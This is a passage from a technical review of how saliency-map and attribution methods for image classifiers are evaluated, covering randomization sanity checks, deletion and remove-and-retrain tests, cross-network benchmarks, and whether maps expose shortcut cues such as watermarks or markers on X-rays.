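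The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly did, even when no learned weights were left. Gradient times input maps kept the outline while the signs changed, as integrated gradients did in the earlier bird example.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of the false labels. A network trained this way on handwritten digits learns nothing general about what a 0 looks like, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the digit's shape remained easy to see in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network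 was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter across an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The slope for a pixel in this network depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the slopes there are equal, but it changes at an edge. The slopes therefore change too, and the edge appears on the map even if the filter is random. Since the edges in a photo usually include the outline of the main object, such a map can look plausible even for a network that has learned nothing.

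### What the critics changed

The dispute over integrated gradients began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random and learned weights gave similar explanations. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply by two of the inventors of integrated gradients, attributed this finding to how the workshop paper had compared the maps. The comparison ignored the signs of the scores, and it used white digits on a black background with a black baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so two maps agree on most of the image whatever the weights are.

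Sundararajan and Taly measured the similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Most of the remaining correlation came from the pixel values that integrated gradients multiplies into its scores, since two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit image have a correlation of about 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

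The same multiplication affects maps of photos. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left it out in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, integrated gradients maps looked random once three layers had random weights, and were about half as similar to the original as the usual version was. For a text classifier, both versions changed quickly. The signed scores of integrated gradients therefore depend on what the network has learned, and the 2018 criticism applies mainly to the unsigned pictures that many programs draw from them. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and said they had not shown the method to be trustworthy.

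Yona and Greenfeld (2021) offer a more limited defence of guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that when a photo contains a single centred object, trained and random networks may both respond mostly to that object, so their maps could be similar and both correct. They created images in which a digit could appear with a rectangle or circle, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map covered the espresso, while a random network's map covered both photos.

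These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The method is still unsafe for ordinary photos, because a developer would get nearly the same map from a working network and a broken one. The evidence also consists mainly of example maps judged by eye.

Results can depend on the network too. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran randomization tests on three object-detection networks. They scored the change in the maps by eye, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU functions, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there it returns the plain gradient. The study used only 15 images, but it shows why a method's pass on one network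 can't be assumed to hold for another.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomization test to rank methods. A common way to measure how much a map has changed is structural similarity, which compares matching patches of two maps and depends on whether their bright and dark spots vary together. In two maps of independent random noise they almost never do, so the similarity is close to zero, which counts as a good result. A program that ignored the network and drew new noise each time would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps explain why they also score well. The measure penalizes smooth maps. Adebayo and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps were among the least changed by this measure, alongside guided backpropagation, but Adebayo and colleagues still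 judged that Grad-CAM passed.

Randomizing the top layers can also leave much of a network's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and found that its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. A faithful saliency map should therefore also stay largely the same after this randomization.

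Networks without skip connections also keep some of their behaviour after randomization. If the untouched early layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot recover that information, so the lake should stay dark on the map. Strong signals also tend to remain strong. If a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of signals, one group ten times as strong as the other, and the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. A faithful method should therefore produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomization, and a method could get a perfect score only by adding noise or leaving something out.

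Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped invent LRP, still accept that a change in the model should change the explanation. They recommend using randomization as a pass-or-fail test, not as a way to compare the methods that pass. That seems right, because a map that stays the same when the whole network is randomized is no evidence of what the network learned, but a map that changes could be either faithful or noise.

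### Removing the highlighted pixels

Removal tests keep the trained network and change the image. A deletion test removes the pixels or patches that a map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Suppose an image has four patches. Removing them in one map's order lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while using another map's order lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The average height of the curve is about 0.28 for the first map and 0.58 for the second, so the first does better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher curve is better.

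Deletion and randomization tests can favour different methods. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than the latter three methods when they randomized the network.

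A falling deletion curve is ambiguous, though, because an image full of grey holes is unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of normal ImageNet photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photos, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images. A map could do well in a deletion test by highlighting pixels whose removal disrupts the network's predictions, whether or not the network relies on those pixels in normal images.

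ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate better saliency maps.

On three photo collections, the best-known methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Two of its variants did much better than chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much the maps vary. The three basic methods also did slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that strongly negative pixels ranked as high as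 strongly positive ones.

ROAR avoids unfamiliar images by retraining, but this means it tests a different network from the one the map explains. If a network recognizes cats by their whiskers, a faithful map marks the whiskers. The new network, trained on images with the whiskers removed, can learn to use the ears and remain just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause this problem, and suggest removing more and more pixels to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

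Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) later showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area also affects the score, because it leaks information. If a map covers a bird exactly, removing that area leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a new network could learn to recognize the bird. They proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which reduces this effect and uses up to 99% less computation because it needs no retraining.

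However, Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. In the 2026 version of their paper, blurring still lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. In a simpler experiment that used no map, removing a random half of the pixels from bird photos left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%. The rectangle would therefore score far better on ROAR, although both selections were random. Accuracy fell further with the rectangle because it can hide a bird's entire head, whereas scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours.

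Song and colleagues also prove that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all its information about the network. For example, images might have two pixels, each black or white at random, with the first pixel determining the label. Half of the maps rank the first pixel highest and half the second, depending on the network. Removing the top-ranked pixel then leaves the label readable in half of the cases. If processing makes every map rank the first pixel highest, the label is never readable after removal. This gives the best possible ROAR score, but the maps are now the same for every network.

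This casts doubt on ROAR's favourable results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. The advantage of the two methods may come partly from the shape of the regions they remove. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score.

### A breast MRI example

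What replaces the removed patches still matters in current medical work. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. It compared four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: an extreme "black", an extreme "white" or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the transformer from using the patch at all, so it needs no replacement. The table gives average deletion scores for three of the methods and for removing patches in random order. Lower scores are better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to explain a particular class.

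| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. Someone who ran only the black-patch test might conclude that saliency maps are useless. The black and white values were outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so using them probably lowered the network's confidence whichever patches were removed. The two leading methods also swap places between columns, but this is weaker evidence than the change in the gap because their confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM, which is meant to correct a flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging, did worse than Grad-CAM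 in all four columns.

The ranking depended more clearly on whether a method explains a particular class. Ordinary attention rollout makes one map for all classes, so comparing it with Grad-CAM's map for a single class is uneven. With attention masking, rollout scored 0.413 and Grad-CAM 0.336 (lower is better). When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, behind rollout. Grad-CAM is not normally used this way, but the reversal suggests that part of its lead came from targeting a single class.

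The network was right only 57% of the time, which limits how far the ranking of methods applies to better networks. The test is still valid, because a faithful map should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific maps highlight the lesion, even though the methods' deletion scores differ considerably. A doctor could not have told from these maps which methods were more faithful.

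Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and don't compare saliency maps fairly.

### Comparing maps with a known answer

Synthetic images avoid some of these problems because researchers control what is in them. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn birds whose species depends on the combination of parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, showing ordinary background where a removal test would leave a grey hole. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn image also resembles images the network was trained on. The drop in the network's score shows how much it relied on the beak, and researchers can compare that drop with the importance the saliency map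 assigns to the same area.

This comparison tests faithfulness more directly than most, because the reference answer comes from the network's own behaviour. But it measures the effect of removing a part, which is only one meaning of importance, and a network can behave differently on simple drawings than on photos. In Yona and Greenfeld's digit-and-shape task, the reference answer comes from the task's design. A network can reach 99% accuracy only by using the right object, so a good map has to highlight that object.

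Medical researchers more often compare maps with an expert's markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of the signs of disease. Other radiologists also marked the same images, to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short on small areas and complicated shapes.

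One measure of agreement is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and the map marks those and 200 others, the score is 100/300, or 0.33. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes such spillover hard to avoid for a small lesion, so a low score can result from the map's low resolution alone.

A low score can have other causes. The network may have relied on something outside the lesion, such as a tube inserted during treatment, in which case a faithful map should differ from the radiologist's annotation. It may have needed only the rim of the lesion, as in the eye disease example of Sundararajan and colleagues. Or it may have used the whole lesion and the map failed to show it. Only the last is a failure of faithfulness. A high score is also ambiguous, because a map that tends to highlight prominent structures can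 cover a lesion whether or not the network used it.

Agreement between a saliency map and a radiologist measures the map's plausibility and the network's skill as well as the map's faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident, which is consistent with the network's skill affecting agreement. Poor agreement is a serious problem for a hospital that wants heatmaps to point to disease, whatever the cause. But a developer who wants to know what the network uses can't tell from poor agreement whether to repair the network or distrust the map.

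### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, and an August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows that their results carry over poorly to newer designs. The benchmark applied 13 methods to one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformer-based networks, using the same 1,000 photos. One measure, the pointing game, counts how often a map's brightest pixel falls inside a rectangle around the object. Another measures the share of the map's total brightness that falls within the object's exact outline.

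| Network | Grad-CAM: peak inside the box | Grad-CAM: share inside the outline | VarGrad: share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
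| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 applicable methods scored at least 0.92 against the boxes. These scores are weak evidence of accurate localization, because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average and usually included the centre. A random point landed inside a box about half the time, and any compact map with its peak near the middle would score highly. Grad-CAM's three perfect box scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60 against the exact outlines, which means that at least 40% of the brightness lay outside the object. No method that Nishankar and colleagues tested against the outlines exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

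Several rankings reversed from one network to another. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM came first or tied for first on five networks and last on EfficientViT-B2, where it did worse than a random point. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position in an activation map separately, fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Integrated gradients fell from 0.92 to 0.64 between the same two networks. The average correlation between the rankings on different networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17.

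The networks also differed in size, from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so design may not explain every difference in the results. With only eight networks, small differences in rank mean little, but the large reversals show that a method's success on ResNet-50 is not a reason to trust it on a transformer.

Localization in ordinary photos is ambiguous in the same way as agreement with a radiologist, because a network may legitimately use the background. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness either, since a map that is nearly flat for every image will be stable without explaining anything. When Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered the image, attention rollout on ViT-B/16 changed less than any other method, but its peak fell inside the box around the object only 64% of the time, barely above chance.

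The benchmark's direct measures of faithfulness were the least conclusive. Faithfulness correlation alters random groups of pixels and measures whether groups with higher total saliency scores cause larger changes in the output. A perfect score is 1, but the averages for every method and network lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). On a second measure, which removes pixels step by step, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S.

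The near-zero correlations could mean that all the maps are equally unfaithful, but the test may have been too weak. Each trial altered only 224 of the 50,176 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, and Nishankar and colleagues ran 20 trials per image instead of the software's default of 100. They also discarded the signs of the scores beforehand, so pixels that raised the output counted the same as pixels that lowered it. They limit their conclusion to these settings and leave tests with other numbers of pixels and trials to future work.

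## Whether the tools reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

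Finding shortcuts is the strongest practical case for attribution tools because testing on similar data doesn't expose these shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues showed how misleading such a test can be by comparing two classifiers that sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity. One had learned from giveaways such as authors' names and scored 94.0% on held-out posts. The other, trained after many such words were removed, scored 88.6%. On web pages from other sources, the first classifier scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

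An explanation could expose a model's reliance on the wrong cue before the model reaches its users. The explanation doesn't have to be perfect, because a developer has access to the model and can check any suspicion. In images, wrong cues also tend to lie away from the object, where even a coarse saliency map can point to them.

### Three cases and the evidence behind them

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then fitted a simple linear classifier to features from an early layer of an image network. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

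They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25. The researchers didn't need LIME to establish that the shortcut existed, since they had planted it and confirmed it with the 60 photos. The experiment is only suggestive evidence that explanations help, because no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, and almost half of the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation.

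The horse case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used LRP to compare two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos. One was a deep convolutional network. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising local patterns in an image. The two models recognised horses about equally well. The deep network's map centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed before.

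Editing the photos confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photo, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. The deep network's output hardly changed when the tag was erased. The researchers edited only a few photos, but because they changed nothing except the tag, the edits are much stronger evidence than the saliency map. The best-known shortcut found with a saliency map was therefore in a model that wasn't a deep network.

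The deep network used a different shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups maps with similar patterns. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the image borders, where software had added padding to make the photos square. The padding on aeroplane photos was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

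In the COVID-19 case, poor results on outside data came before the saliency maps. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published systems for detecting the disease on chest X-rays. The positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. The gap remained with simpler models, and when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

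Saliency maps then suggested what the networks were using. DeGrave and colleagues made them with Expected Gradients, which has the same formula as GradientSHAP. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Those letters differed in style between the sources. Averaging the images from each source, which requires no model, showed the same difference.

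DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of almost 300 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image more than the letters had, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they usually appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds far more than most random patches did.

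The maps helped identify possible shortcuts in the horse and COVID-19 cases, but edits to the images established that the models relied on them. Neither study systematically checked whether the maps would also highlight the cue for a model that did not rely on it. The deep network's map of the horse photo comes closest to such a check, but it came from a different kind of model and a different version of LRP.

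### The same watermark in three roles

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison with three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos. In the "shortcut" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the photo. In the "balanced" version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it contained no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the photos.

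They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

| Training photos | Tested on shortcut photos | Tested on balanced photos | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

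The shortcut networks lost 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, while the balanced networks lost nothing. So a tool for finding shortcuts should be able to tell the two groups apart.

Clark and colleagues explained predictions for the same test photos with and without the watermark, using the deconvnet, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP. They scored each map by dividing the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of all pixels. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a score of 2 means it receives about 24% of the map's total importance.

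The scores clustered around 1 for photos without the watermark and around 2 for photos with it, whichever version of the collection the network had learned from. Clark and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that a factor accounts for. R² was between 0.45 and 0.67, depending on the method, for whether the test photo had the watermark, but only 0.02 or 0.03 for whether the network came from the shortcut or the balanced group. The shortcut networks had slightly higher scores on average, but a developer with only one network to examine could not use such a small difference. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training highlighted it the most.

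A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 of vehicles stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the shortcut version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photos and brightened half of the vehicle photos. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of the photos in each class and brightened a quarter. The shortcut networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced photos, a larger drop than with the watermark.

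Dark and bright photos were equally informative about the label, so a map that tracked information should have given lightness the same importance in both. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened photos and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. The deconvnet's maps instead gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright photos, and only for the shortcut networks, which is what a developer would want.

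Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the test image, largely independently of the model. This fits the earlier finding that some maps resemble the output of an edge detector. However, a further test suggests a narrower cause for some of the methods. When they reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, the networks performed as well as before, but GradientSHAP and LRP's ε-rule now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the shortcut and balanced networks. The deconvnet and LRP's αβ-rule still gave the watermarked area more importance.

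The black-baseline problem described earlier explains much of this reversal. The baseline here was zero, so these three methods in effect multiply each score by the pixel's value. Pale watermark pixels have values near 1 in the normal encoding and near 0 in the reversed one. This is a serious fault in maps made with default settings, but a different baseline would change it.

### When a faithful map should mark a useless feature

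A highlighted watermark can also be a correct description of a sound model. This can happen if the watermark is a suppressor, like the hum-only sensor described earlier: a feature that has no relation to the label but lets a model subtract noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out how much a model should rely on one when both features are noisy:

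x₁ = z + η₁, x₂ = η₂

Here z is the label, either 1 or −1, and the noise terms η₁ and η₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the features are equally noisy and their noise correlation c is 0.5, the suppressor gets half as much weight as the informative feature, with the opposite sign. It gets no weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. The plain gradient returns these weights, so it faithfully marks the suppressor as a feature the model uses. A deletion test also marks it, because the classifier makes larger errors without it.

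Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, the gradient is wrong about x₂. But the definition concerns the data, so it does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A developer who removed x₂ as a suspected shortcut would make a good model worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* concludes that, in practice, attributions cannot distinguish suppressors from confounders, the features behind shortcuts. Someone also has to look at the data. In the cat and dog experiment, counting watermarks would have been enough, because 80% against 20% indicates a possible shortcut, while 50% against 50% does not.

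A watermark can act as a suppressor when it covers part of an animal. The brightness of a pixel on a dog's ear then depends on both the ear and the watermark, and watermark pixels on the plain background nearby help a network estimate how much to subtract. The balanced networks may have learned to do this, in which case their maps correctly marked the watermark.

Suppression cannot explain the results for the networks that had never seen a watermark, since they could not have learned to subtract it. The watermarks still disturbed their predictions somewhat, as their AUROC was 0.90 on clean photos and 0.87 on balanced ones. A faithful map should show pixels that disturb a prediction, even if the network never learned to use them as a cue.

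Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions when they scored the maps, which may also have hidden a difference between the shortcut and balanced networks. Suppose two watermark pixels score 5 and 5 in a network that takes the watermark as evidence of a dog, and 5 and −5 in a network that cancels it out. The totals are 10 and 0 with signs, but both are 10 without them. In earlier tests of integrated gradients, signed scores responded to the network's weights much more than unsigned scores did.

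The 2026 result therefore counts most against the common practice of treating a bright patch over a suspicious object as proof that the model has learned a shortcut. It also counts against unsigned maps with default settings, which matters because many people use them. It is weaker evidence that attributions in general misdescribe the model, because Clark and colleagues tested one small type of convolutional network and did not compare each map with how much the watermark changed that network's output.

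### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in the watermark experiment knew which cue to look for, but developers often don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis on knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a cue in one class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

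To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network's score was the fraction of these images whose prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it for spurious networks, which relied on it, but they also raised false alarms by highlighting it for normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For the plain gradient on dog photos, the average similarity was 0.71 for spurious networks and 0.76 for normal ones, so the maps for normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal. Guided backpropagation produced the maps most similar to the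 ideal for spurious networks on all three tasks, but it was also among the worst methods for false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only predictions, and the researchers warned one group in advance about possible spurious cues. For the network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without explanations, whether or not people had been warned. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but their median rating was still in the middle of the scale. Only TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names, lowered the median to 2, and only among people who had been warned.

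Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity figures are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a possible 1 for detecting a known cue. They replaced the human viewer with a second program, trained to tell from a single heatmap whether the network behind it relied on a planted cue. For each cue they used 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for testing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On simple drawings of shapes, the program was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole image.

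This is good evidence that heatmaps contain information about shortcuts that people fail to see. Cardozo and colleagues say the traces are often imperceptible to a human viewer. However, their program learned from networks already labelled by whether they relied on that cue, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut has no such labelled networks.

Sometimes the image being explained doesn't contain the cue. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training photos, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause of such a mistake, because the photo had no patch to highlight. Tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it revealed the patch.

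Other cues are in the image, but a viewer can't recognise them. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can tell a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify features that would let them do so reliably. If a model uses sex as a shortcut, a map might mark the pixels it relies on and still seem to show only ordinary brain tissue. Their method, OSCAR, replaces inspection of single maps with a statistical comparison across models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions within meaningful parts of many images, and reports that this detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. Both continue the approach of SpRAy, which found the aeroplane padding after people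 had missed it.

### Checking a cue directly

A developer who already suspects a cue can test it without a map by adding it to images that lack it, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and counting how often the prediction changes. The result is easy to interpret and directly measures whether the model relies on the cue. Attributions such as SHAP values cannot reliably show this in general, by the theorem on spurious features described earlier. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, ordinary test scores clearly separated the shortcut networks from the balanced ones, while the maps barely did.

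An edit needs a control, because any unfamiliar object can change a network's output. DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches for this purpose. Removing a cue also leaves a gap that something must fill, as in the deletion tests described earlier. Some cues are hard to edit at all. A tag is easy to erase, but removing the signs of a patient's sex from a brain scan requires knowing what they are.

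Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training their model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one suspected cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If such a network can distinguish the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. These detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can only test for cues that developers already suspect, and finding a shortcut in the data does not prove that a given model uses it.

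Testing a model on data from elsewhere is the best first check for an unknown shortcut, because the developer doesn't need to suspect a particular cue. A fall in performance doesn't identify the cue, though. Maps are most useful at this point, because they can suggest candidate cues for the developer to add, remove or swap. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) combines finding candidates and testing them in one procedure. It groups attribution maps to locate suspicious regions, then masks those regions, or suppresses them inside the network, to see whether performance changes.

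Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut that works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam passed through the body, at both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies partly on detecting men will look accurate in both. Testing it on men and women separately would expose this, because sex can't help it tell patients apart within either group.

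## How far SHAP values change between runs, settings and methods

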